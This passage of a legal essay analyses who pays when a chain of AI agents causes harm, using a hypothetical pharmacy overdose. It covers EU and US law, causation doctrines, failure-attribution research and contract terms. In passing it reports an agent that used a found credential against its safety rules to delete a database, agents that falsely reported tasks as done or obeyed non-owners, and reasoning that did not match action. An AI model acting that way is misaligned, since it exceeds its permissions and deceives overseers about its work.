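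The Directive leaves open whether a defect can be "attributable" to the design when the component also contributed. If it could, nearly every maker of a defective part could escape liability by naming a safeguard the assembler left out. Courts should therefore limit the defence to parts that were reasonably safe in themselves. The question is then again whether a dose without a unit is safe, and the patient has the stronger argument that it is not.

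If the court finds both agents defective, the patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from the seller. The pharmacy's decision to switch off the check does not reduce this amount, because a third party's act does not lower a manufacturer's liability. The seller can then pursue the dosing provider. Its claim against the pharmacy would depend on national law, since the Directive gives recourse only against other firms that are liable under it.

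The patient might still want to sue the pharmacy, for example if the seller were insolvent. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped with claims based on fault through disclosure rules and a presumption of causation. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Without it, the patient would have to prove the pharmacy's carelessness under ordinary national rules.

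### Article 25 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets safety requirements that regulators enforce. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. Deployers have fewer duties.

Under Article 25, another firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that stays high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A pharmacy that turned a general office assistant into a dosing tool could become a provider. The original provider then has to give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk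 one.

The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any firm that supplies AI systems, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must set out the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

Under the Act's original timetable, most high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties may therefore not apply to a patient injured in 2026.

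Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that the Act's distinction between providers and deployers fits AI agents badly. If an agent calls another firm's tool at run time, responsibility spreads across model providers, system providers, deployers and tool providers. None of them can see the whole chain of decisions, and the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

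This criticism is right about the categories. The pharmacy deploys the orchestrator, but it is hard to say whether it also deploys a dosing agent it has never heard of. The duty to have a written agreement is more useful than the criticism suggests, though. A seller cannot agree terms with a supplier its orchestrator has not found yet, so to comply it would have to limit a high-risk orchestrator to suppliers under contract, or perhaps have the orchestrator accept standard terms that promise the necessary information. Either would have made the accident less likely. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems. Software that calculates doses for individual patients may well be high-risk as a medical device, but a coding agent that deletes a database probably is not.

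A breach of the AI Act does not by itself entitle the victim to damages, but it can support a claim under the Directive through the presumption for products that break mandatory safety rules. According to the recitals, the presumption covers a product that lacks logging functions required by law.

### California's AB 316

California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316) on 13 October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. Unions supported it, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

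The rule is now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, including model developers, system providers and deployers. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They keep every other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can still show that another person or entity was at fault. An amendment on 2 September 2025 clarified the effect on other defences, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis.

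Defendants in negligence cases can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent act came between their carelessness and the injury. California's AB 316 prevents a firm from presenting its own software as that independent actor, a restriction that Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls "narrow but targeted". The firm's argument was already weak if the software is only its tool.

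A firm can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, and its evidence may look similar to the evidence for an autonomy defense. But it has to show that a careful firm would not have expected harm of this kind, whereas an autonomy defense would excuse the firm because the machine chose the act, even if the danger was obvious. PocketOS's supplier would find unforeseeability hard to show, since a careful firm would expect that an agent with working credentials and a delete command might delete things.

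Suppose the patient in the pharmacy case sues the pharmacy and both system providers in California. Neither the pharmacy nor the orchestrator's seller can argue that the orchestrator decided on millilitres by itself. The dosing provider doesn't need that argument, because its agent did what it was designed to do, and its defence is that the design was reasonable.

AB 316 preserves evidence about the fault of a "person or entity", and an AI agent is neither. So if the seller still wants to blame the dosing agent, it has to show that the agent's provider was careless, for instance in offering an agent that omits units. The seller can also point to the pharmacy's decision to switch off the check, and the pharmacy can answer that the seller let its orchestrator guess.

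None of this determines who pays the $1,000,000. AB 316 creates no new right to sue, so the patient still has to prove negligence or a product defect. On its wording, every company it covers loses the defence, although Srinivasan criticises it for not specifying which of several companies does. It contains no rule for choosing among those companies or ranking their responsibility.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

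Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, rejects the idea that AI agents act by themselves. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a consultant's article (Brinsa, 2026), reports that he promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it following its instructions.

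Brinsa points out that PocketOS is a counterexample to the claim about audit trails. Its agent broke its written safety rules by using a credential it found in an unrelated file, but it stayed within the access that the credential gave it, and people had created that access. The pharmacy's orchestrator is also a difficult case for the claim, since nobody instructed it to write millilitres. Ferguson's conclusion that firms must answer for their tools can still hold in both cases, but it has to rest on who set up the system, because the instructions alone don't explain the harm.

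Ferguson wants to use the FTC's existing powers, and suggested that its authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. In April 2026 he told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The Austin remarks are a statement of enforcement policy that does not bind courts or give the patient a claim against anyone.

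They also do not mean that Ferguson would hold every supplier responsible. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate consumer reviews. He argued that the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The day he dissented, he also supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. He would therefore be unlikely to pursue a dosing provider that described its agent accurately, and more likely to pursue a seller that advertised safety checks its orchestrator did not perform.

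## Can a victim prove which link failed?

EU courts can order disclosure and presume some of the facts. But in a US civil case, the patient has to prove that a particular firm's carelessness, or a defect in its product, more likely than not caused the overdose. Most of the evidence is in the defendants' logs, and even specialists who read complete logs often disagree about which step went wrong.

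### Two faults that do harm only together

Courts start with but-for cause. They ask whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken reasonable care. If not, the defendant's carelessness was a cause.

Several firms in the pharmacy case could meet this test, because the overdose probably would not have happened if the dosing agent had given a unit, if the orchestrator had rejected numbers without units, or if the pharmacist had checked the dose. The law does not require a single cause, so the dosing provider cannot avoid liability by showing that the orchestrator could also have prevented the overdose.

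Proving this is harder, because each agent passes when an expert tests it alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise even when every component works as designed, so checking each one cannot replace checking the whole system. The patient's expert has to test the two agents together, in the versions that ran on the day, and show what the orchestrator would have done with "5 mg". An AI model can respond differently to the same input, so the expert can only estimate how likely the orchestrator was to write 5 ml anyway.

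The but-for test gives the wrong answer when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the injury. Suppose the orchestrator had consulted two dosing agents as a cross-check and both had returned a bare "5". Each provider could truthfully say that the patient would have been injured even without its mistake. US courts make an exception here and treat both faults as causes, as they did in old cases in which separate fires merged before reaching the victim's property.

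### Doctrines that relax the proof

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof, so each shooter was liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his. This rule, called alternative liability, applies only if all the defendants were careless towards the victim and one of them caused the harm. Courts generally also want the victim to sue everyone who might have caused it.

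The rule does not fit the pharmacy case, because the faults there combined. It would fit if the orchestrator had asked two dosing agents, both had carelessly returned bare numbers, and nobody had recorded which answer the orchestrator used. A provider could then clear itself by using its log to prove that its agent had returned a number other than 5.

Sometimes an accident is evidence of carelessness. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from an upper window onto a man in the street, who could not say why it fell. The court thought that barrels do not fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless, and left the flour dealer to explain. This inference is called res ipsa loquitur, "the thing speaks for itself", and Gabison and Xian suggest it for opaque AI systems. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily does not happen without negligence. In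 the traditional version, the defendant must also have had exclusive control of the cause, and the victim must not have contributed to the accident. In most US states the jury may then infer negligence but does not have to.

A tenfold overdose on a repeat order probably meets the first condition, but control is harder to show because three firms ran parts of the process. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) offers some help. Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had charge of him to explain what happened, although he could not say which of them had hurt him. The pharmacy's patient was no better able to see what went wrong. But Ybarra's doctors and nurses were all caring for the same patient, and courts have been reluctant to apply the case to defendants who lack that connection. The dosing provider may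 know no more than the patient about what the orchestrator did with its answer.

Product liability has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. Under section 3 of the Restatement on products liability, a jury may infer an unidentified defect if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes were not solely responsible. In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), a woman died in a house fire that her family blamed on the refrigerator's wiring and the defendants blamed on grease on the stove. New York's highest court held that the family had to exclude causes other than the refrigerator, and that its expert evidence was enough to reach a jury. In the pharmacy, each system provider would blame the other's agent. The patient has a fairly good argument against the orchestrator's seller, because the orchestrator wrote "ml" and a contributing cause elsewhere does not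 defeat the inference. The argument against the dosing provider is weaker, since a correct number hardly looks like a malfunction.

Market share liability relaxes the victim's burden of proof the most, but it is the worst fit for chains of AI agents. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, and could not tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market, each of which would pay in proportion to its share. The court could do this because all the makers sold the same drug, so a firm's sales roughly measured the risk it had created. That reasoning doesn't carry over to dosing agents, which differ in how they report doses, and one log entry can identify the agent that answered.

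In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan argues that courts should adopt a malfunction doctrine within negligence. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability as the main basis for claims against developers of general-purpose models. Under this doctrine, if a model behaved much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance, the victim could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

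This doctrine would help the patient if a court decided that the orchestrator was a service, so that product liability did not apply. A tenfold overdose clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. But the doctrine replaces only proof of carelessness, so the patient would still have to show whose system malfunctioned. It is also designed for claims against model developers, while the most likely fault here is in the rules that the orchestrator's seller wrote. However, a court that accepted the doctrine against developers would have little reason to reject it against a seller.

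### How often can investigators find the faulty step?

Researchers have measured how well AI models can find what went wrong from the log of a failed run. Much of this work builds on Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The usual definition of a decisive step is close to but-for cause. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed.

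The first experiments on Who&When had an AI model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly halve it to find the error. The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Newer methods do much better. Deng and colleagues map which steps used which earlier results, then trace errors along those links. On the same runs, their method scored 72.3% for agents and 52.7% for steps.

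Scores are higher on planted errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small ranking program on labelled failures. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the planted cases with text logs, but in only 27.1% of a set of natural failures.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains much of the gap. In one of the systems in *Who&When Pro*, a simple classifier found the planted error in all 311 runs. It looked at each step in isolation, so it must have picked up traces that the planting left in the text. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found the error in 58.8%. On natural failures in another collection, GPT-4.1 beat a similar classifier by 54.5% to 20.0%. Nobody planted the missing unit in the pharmacy, so a court should look at the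 results for natural failures.

| Failures | Who ran the test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 natural (Who&When) | Original experiments, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| The same 184 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| 220 natural, full records | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same 220, outputs only | Chen and colleagues | about 54% | about 17% |
| 300 planted | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

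The 220 natural failures come from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, who also tested which records matter. With full records, the investigating model had every agent's inputs, outputs and tool logs, and the system's configuration. Without the inputs and configuration, its accuracy in identifying the exact step that failed fell by almost half. An outsider such as the patient may start with even fewer records.

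Records of handoffs also help, mainly by reducing the work of an investigation. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the handoffs back from the final result to the steps that produced it. In the paper's main tests, this was only 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method, but it used 66% to 90% less text.

The 72.3% result for naming the agent does not by itself prove a patient's case, even though it exceeds the "more likely than not" threshold. The patient has to connect the injury to something a firm did carelessly, which is closer to naming the step than the agent, and the best result for naming the step on the natural failures above is barely over half. An average over many runs is also weak evidence of how reliable the method is on one particular accident.

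The benchmarks depend on judgment. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three screened experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 logs. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. Each side in a lawsuit could probably find a competent expert to support it.

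The result also depends on how the failure is defined. Under the "earliest error" rule, the decisive step in the pharmacy case is the dosing agent's bare "5", if that counts as an error at all. Chen and colleagues instead place the failure at the missed check when a later component has the job of catching the error, which could point to the orchestrator. Negligence law can treat both as causes, so identifying a single culprit does not fully answer the court's question.

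### Rerunning the accident

A better way to show cause is to restore the system to its state just before the suspected error, change only the suspected cause, and let the system continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) propose this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, arguing that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished log.

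The restored copy also has to behave like the original, and a mismatch can go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied a test system at 24 points. The system used no AI model, and its tools failed at random. The copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. The final outcome was the same throughout, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask whether the patient's expert had compared a rerun with the original or only with another rerun.

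Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on its developer's servers. The expert can instead run each version many times and compare the results. Suppose 100 reruns of the pharmacy's order produce the overdose 60 times, and 100 reruns with "mg" added to the dosing agent's answer produce it 8 times. If adding the unit never turns a good run into a bad one, the missing unit made the difference in 52 of the 60 bad runs, or 87%. The patient has then proved that the omission was a cause. If the overdose still occurred 35 times with the unit, the share would be 25 out of 60, or 42%. On that evidence, the patient's claim against the dosing provider would fail, even though the omission clearly raised the risk. Some US courts use the same arithmetic in drug and chemical cases, where they look for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

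The claim against the orchestrator's seller is easier to prove this way. A rule that stopped the orchestrator whenever a number lacked a unit should bring the overdoses close to zero.

Firms already investigate their own agents this way. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents in commercial use, describes collecting the complete run, the tool results, the instructions and any recent changes to them for each confirmed failure. Where feasible, investigators then replay the case, varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If they can't isolate the cause, they record it as "unknown" or as having several causes. Engineers can stop there, but a patient who can't identify the cause loses unless one of the relaxed doctrines applies.

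### How many failures lie between agents?

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted the failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types. They attributed about 32% of the failures to misalignment between agents (37% in an earlier version of the study) and the rest to the design of the system or poor checking of the work.

The 32% somewhat overstates how often the fault lies in the handoff. It includes the 13.2% of failures in which an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, which can happen inside a single agent. That leaves about 19% for problems such as ignoring what another agent sent or, like the pharmacy's orchestrator, failing to ask for clarification. An AI model applied most of the labels by reading finished runs, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such labels cannot establish cause. Cemri and colleagues report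 that checking failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". Their figures show which problems are common, but not whether a particular handoff caused a particular accident.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied responsibility in a system shared by several people and agents. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a group of AI agents that had email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Some agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret, but didn't properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

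The firm that supplies the model, the owner who configures the agent and an outsider who messages it can all contribute to one such act. Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for the harm, but their experiment shows why an agent's own status report is weak evidence of what it did. If the dosing agent had reported "dose confirmed", that would prove only that it had sent those words.

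### Which records would settle the pharmacy case?

A handful of records would answer most of the factual questions.

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's exact request | Whether it asked for a bare number, which would help the dosing provider | The firm running the orchestrator; the dosing provider |
| The dosing agent's exact reply | Whether the unit was missing or the orchestrator dropped it | The same two firms |
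| The selection log, and the dosing agent's card and documentation as they stood that day | Whether the seller's rules let in agents that declare no units, and whether the provider had stated that doses are in milligrams | The firm running the orchestrator; the dosing provider |
| The versions of both models, their instructions and settings | Whether a rerun tests the systems that caused the accident | The system providers; the model developers |
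| The history of the pharmacist's check | Who switched it off, and when | The pharmacy |

Investigators can easily overlook which version of its instructions an agent was following when an accident happened. The agents in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues could rewrite their own instruction files. In a system like that, the instructions an investigator finds a week later may not be the ones that produced the accident.

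Existing standards cover part of this. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, lets each service pass on an identifier with its request, so firms can match their logs afterwards. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has conventions for recording which agent and model handled a call. Recording the text of the messages is optional, partly because it may contain personal data. A firm can therefore follow the conventions and still have a log that proves the orchestrator called the dosing agent but omits the "5". For a medical order, the text is the most important record, and the pharmacy should keep it and protect it like its other patient records.

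Under A2A, each task has an identifier, and an agent's card states a version and can carry a digital signature. The signature helps to show which firm published the card, but not which model answered on a given day, because the provider can change the model without changing the card. Shapira and colleagues found that outsiders could impersonate an agent's owner. In February 2026, the US standards body NIST started an initiative on AI agents whose priorities include identity, authorisation and security.

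No single firm is likely to have all these records, and the patient has none of them. After filing a lawsuit, the patient can demand documents from the defendants and subpoena other firms. But the complaint has to be plausible before the patient can do this, and the patient may not yet know that a dosing provider exists. The pharmacy is the natural first defendant because the patient knows it, and the patient may be able to identify the other firms from its records.

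Some logs may be gone by the time a victim seeks them. A firm has to preserve evidence once it should expect a lawsuit. If it loses electronic records after that, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the firm, but only if the firm meant to keep them from the other side. A firm that never made a log, or deleted it on a routine 30-day schedule before anyone complained, normally faces no such penalty, which is one argument for making logs compulsory. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. A firm that expects to be sued has a similar reason to avoid making detailed logs.

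### Why a model's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text is not reliable evidence of what they did. In 13.2% of the failures, the action did not match the reasoning. An orchestrator could write "the dose is 5 mg" in its reasoning and still put 5 ml in the instruction.

A model's explanation after the event, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession", is even weaker evidence. Models also seem to be poor judges of their own mistakes. In an experiment cited by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models explicitly corrected wrong claims from their own reasoning 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same claims were presented, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool.

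Investigators still rely on agents' written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from the logs of one system, three leading models' accuracy at finding the planted error fell by 42 to 46 percentage points from below 60%, so they found few of the errors.

The orchestrator's written reasoning can still suggest what to test. If it mentions that the patient's last prescription was for 5 ml of a different medicine, the expert can delete that prescription from the input, rerun the order many times, and see whether the overdoses stop.

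## How is the loss divided once several firms are liable?

Suppose the patient overcomes the problems of proof and wins against four firms: the pharmacy, the orchestrator's seller, the dosing provider and the developer of the orchestrator's model. The claim against the developer is the weakest, but including it shows what a large company with a small share of the fault might have to pay. The jury sets damages at $1,000,000 and assigns 30% of the fault to the pharmacy, 40% to the seller, 20% to the dosing provider and 10% to the developer. These percentages are assumptions, since juries have no formula for them. The dosing provider's share is $200,000, but it has only $50,000, so someone else must bear the other $150,000.

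### Several and joint liability

Under several liability, each firm owes the patient only its own share, so the patient collects $850,000 and bears the remaining $150,000. Arkansas applies this rule to personal injury claims, according to a 2020 survey by the law firm White and Williams.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1,000,000 from any one of the four firms. Alabama keeps the rule in its full form, according to the American Medical Association's *State Laws Chart I* (2026), and the EU's product liability Directive also uses it. If the seller pays everything, it can claim contribution, which means asking the other firms for their shares. State statutes govern most contribution claims, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer. Most states measure the shares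 by fault, but a few divide the loss equally, in which case the developer would owe as much as the seller.

The dosing provider still can't pay its full share. If the courts left the $150,000 gap with whichever firm had paid the patient, the seller would bear $550,000 just because the patient chose to collect from it. It is fairer to spread the gap over the solvent firms in proportion to their fault. Together they are 80% at fault, so the pharmacy takes 30/80 of the gap ($56,250), the seller 40/80 ($75,000) and the developer 10/80 ($18,750).

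| | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint liability, with the gap spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 30% | $300,000 | $356,250 |
| Orchestrator's seller | 40% | $400,000 | $475,000 |
| Dosing provider | 20% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Model developer | 10% | $100,000 | $118,750 |
| Patient (unpaid loss) | none | $150,000 | $0 |

The law firm Kennedys gives the usual justification for joint liability, which is that leaving an innocent victim unpaid is worse than burdening a slightly responsible defendant who can pay. The objection that the developer pays an extra $18,750 because of the finances of a company it has never dealt with has some force for the developer, but much less for the seller. The seller wrote the rules its orchestrator used to choose the dosing provider and could have required any provider to carry insurance, while the patient had no say in either.

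### The mixed systems of US states

Most states now use a rule between these two. The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment describes five systems, three of them mixed: joint liability with uncollectible shares reallocated, joint liability only for defendants above some percentage of fault, and joint liability only for some types of damages.

Texas uses a threshold of 50%, according to *Joint and Several Liability*, a list of reforms kept by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits. None of the four firms reaches it, so the patient would be $150,000 short, as in Arkansas. This outcome is more likely in long chains because each added firm tends to reduce the others' percentages.

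A 2005 West Virginia law combined a threshold with reallocation. Defendants with 30% or less of the fault owed only their own shares, so the patient could have collected everything from the seller but not from the pharmacy, whose share was exactly 30%. If the patient was still unpaid after six months, the court could divide the shortfall among defendants with at least 10% of the fault. The state has since replaced that law.

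In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. Suppose $600,000 of the patient's loss is economic and $400,000 is for pain and suffering. The patient can collect the full $600,000 from the solvent firms, plus their $320,000 share of the rest. The dosing provider alone owes the remaining $80,000. If its $50,000 goes towards that share, the patient is $30,000 short.

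A firm that is vicariously liable for another's wrong generally owes the other's whole share of the damages, even in a state with several liability. If the seller appointed the dosing provider as its legal subagent, or owed the patient a non-delegable duty that the provider breached, the seller owes 60% and the patient collects everything in Arkansas too. Victims' lawyers in such states therefore have a strong reason to argue that one firm was acting for another.

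In many states with several liability, the jury can assign fault to a firm that the patient didn't sue. If the pharmacy persuades the jury that an unidentified drug-data service was 25% to blame, the patient loses 25% of the damages unless they find the service and can still sue it. An orchestrator that picks its helpers at run time gives defendants many absent firms to blame, so a log of its choices helps the patient collect damages as well as prove the case.

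### When the victim was careless too

Suppose the jury clears the developer and assigns its 10% of the fault to the patient, who didn't question receiving ten times the volume of earlier months. In the few states that still follow contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. The rest reduce the damages by the victim's percentage, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018). "Pure" comparative states do this however large the victim's share, while "modified" states cut off recovery at about half. New York is a pure state, but its 2026–27 budget introduced the modified rule for motor accidents, according to the Empire Center, a think tank that wants the change for all claims.

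The patient can now recover $900,000 at most. Under ordinary joint liability, the pharmacy and the seller would still cover the dosing provider's missing $150,000. Zavos objects to this result in an article on *American Motorcycle Association v. Superior Court* (1978), in which the California Supreme Court kept joint liability after adopting comparative fault. Zavos argues that if fault determines who pays, an insolvent defendant's share should fall on everyone at fault, including the plaintiff. The patient would then bear 10/80 of the gap, or $18,750, the same sum the developer paid before. Zavos is consistent, but treats a patient's failure to question a professional as the same kind of fault as selling a careless system.

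### How contracts move the loss

Contribution divides a loss among firms that each bear some of the fault. Indemnity moves the whole loss, or a defined part of it, from one firm to another. The law sometimes implies a right to indemnity, as when an employer who is not at fault recovers from the employee who caused the harm, but most indemnities between businesses are promises in a contract.

The standard terms of suppliers of AI models and agents often combine indemnities with liability caps and make the customer responsible for checking the results. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

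| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer is responsible for | Checking that outputs suit the use, "including where human review is appropriate" | The accuracy and suitability of outputs | The risks of automatic code execution |
| The most the supplier normally owes the customer | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments for the previous 12 months | $100 or fees for the previous six months, whichever is greater |

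The Anthropic column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and the OpenAI column from the May 2025 text of the OpenAI Services Agreement. A newer version of the OpenAI agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such terms. The exceptions to the cap that ConductAtlas quotes from it are unchanged: gross negligence or wilful misconduct, promises to indemnify, and the customer's own bills.

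Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability and has no exception for gross negligence, although a court might refuse to enforce it against a gross negligence claim. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the Agreement", which leaves more room to argue that a contribution claim falls outside it.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, the user decides what access and instructions to give OpenAI's agents, must provide suitable oversight, and is "responsible for actions they take". The terms also state that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. If the orchestrator ran on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would cite that clause as evidence that the seller had misused the model. Agoragentic, a small marketplace for agents, also makes users responsible for whatever agents do with their credentials or under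 their authority.

Both model developers also ask for much wider indemnities than they give. They promise to cover customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, which would not help with an overdose. OpenAI's customer has to cover claims related to the applications it builds, which include the orchestrator. Anthropic's customer has to cover claims related to the inputs it submits. The dosing agent's "5" became an input when the orchestrator passed it to its model, so Anthropic could argue that its customer must cover the overdose claim. The cap does not apply to either customer's promise.

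Indemnities and liability caps can greatly change how the loss is divided in the pharmacy case. Suppose the seller has promised to indemnify the model developer, and the seller's terms cap what it owes the pharmacy at $6,000. Suppose too that a court enforces both clauses and applies the cap to contribution claims. If the patient collects the $1,000,000 from the pharmacy, the pharmacy recovers $6,000 from the seller, $50,000 from the dosing provider and $118,750 from the developer, and bears the remaining $825,250. The developer then recovers its $118,750 from the seller, which pays $124,750 in all, though it had the largest share of the fault.

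If the patient collects from the seller instead, the seller recovers $356,250 from the pharmacy and $50,000 from the dosing provider. It recovers nothing from the developer it promised to protect, so it bears $593,750. The patient's choice of which firm to collect from therefore shifts $469,000 between the pharmacy and the seller, although contribution is supposed to make that choice irrelevant. Under several liability the cap would hardly matter, because the pharmacy would never have paid the seller's share.

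The seller has a good argument against having to indemnify the developer in full. California law governs Anthropic's terms for most customers, and California courts are reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's own active negligence unless the wording is clear. The quoted indemnities don't mention the developer's negligence. If the jury put 10% of the fault on the developer for its own carelessness, the seller could reasonably argue that the developer should bear that 10% of the loss.

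Some buyers get better terms. A version of the OpenAI agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved on 30 April 2026 drops the customer's indemnity, and its liability cap does not apply to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence. Federal law generally stops agencies from making open-ended promises to indemnify, so bargaining power doesn't fully explain these terms. A pharmacy could still ask for the injury exception, though a small one probably wouldn't get it.

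### Terms passed down the tiers

A firm in the middle of the chain often has to accept its supplier's terms and pass them on to its own customers. Anthropic, for example, requires its customers to warn their users not to rely on factual statements in outputs without checking them. The seller would therefore put this warning in its contract with the pharmacy, and could later use it to argue that the pharmacy should have kept the pharmacist's check.

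Contract terms also accumulate when one service gives access to another. Under AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a customer who uses another company's model through Amazon's cloud agrees to that company's terms. The agent seller utxo AG tells users that its model providers' terms apply in addition to its own. Tool makers also have contracts, such as OpenAI's *App Developer Terms*. Each contract can cap liability at a different amount, and the caps together may fall far short of the loss. For example, a firm that owes its customer $1,000,000 may be able to recover only a year's fees from its supplier.

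### Why the patient is not bound

A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so neither these caps nor an indemnity reduces what the patient can claim. An indemnity entitles the developer to recover the money from the seller, but the developer still owes the patient. If the seller goes bankrupt before it can honour the promise, the developer has to pay the $118,750 itself.

The pharmacy deals with the patient directly and could put a waiver on the order form, but courts rarely enforce such waivers for medical care. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's form releasing it from liability for negligence, partly because a sick person has no real chance to bargain.

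The rental businesses in the PocketOS case are in a weaker position than the patient, who suffered a physical injury. Their contracts with PocketOS may have limited what they could recover from it, and US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses against parties with whom the claimant has no contract.

### When the software accepted the terms

The orchestrator found the dosing agent by itself, so no person read the dosing provider's terms, but a contract can still exist. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two parties' software can form a contract even if no individual knew of it or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts, provided the software's action is legally attributable to the party to be bound. The orchestrator's action is attributable to the firm that ran it, since that firm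 chose to let the software make deals.

The caller still has to do something that counts as accepting the terms. If the dosing agent required the caller to send back "terms accepted" before it answered, and the orchestrator did so, the provider has a good case. If the agent's card only linked to the terms, the provider's case is much weaker, because US courts often refuse to enforce terms that a website displays without asking the visitor to agree. Courts have not settled whether, or how much, it matters that software, unlike a hurried shopper, can read every word.

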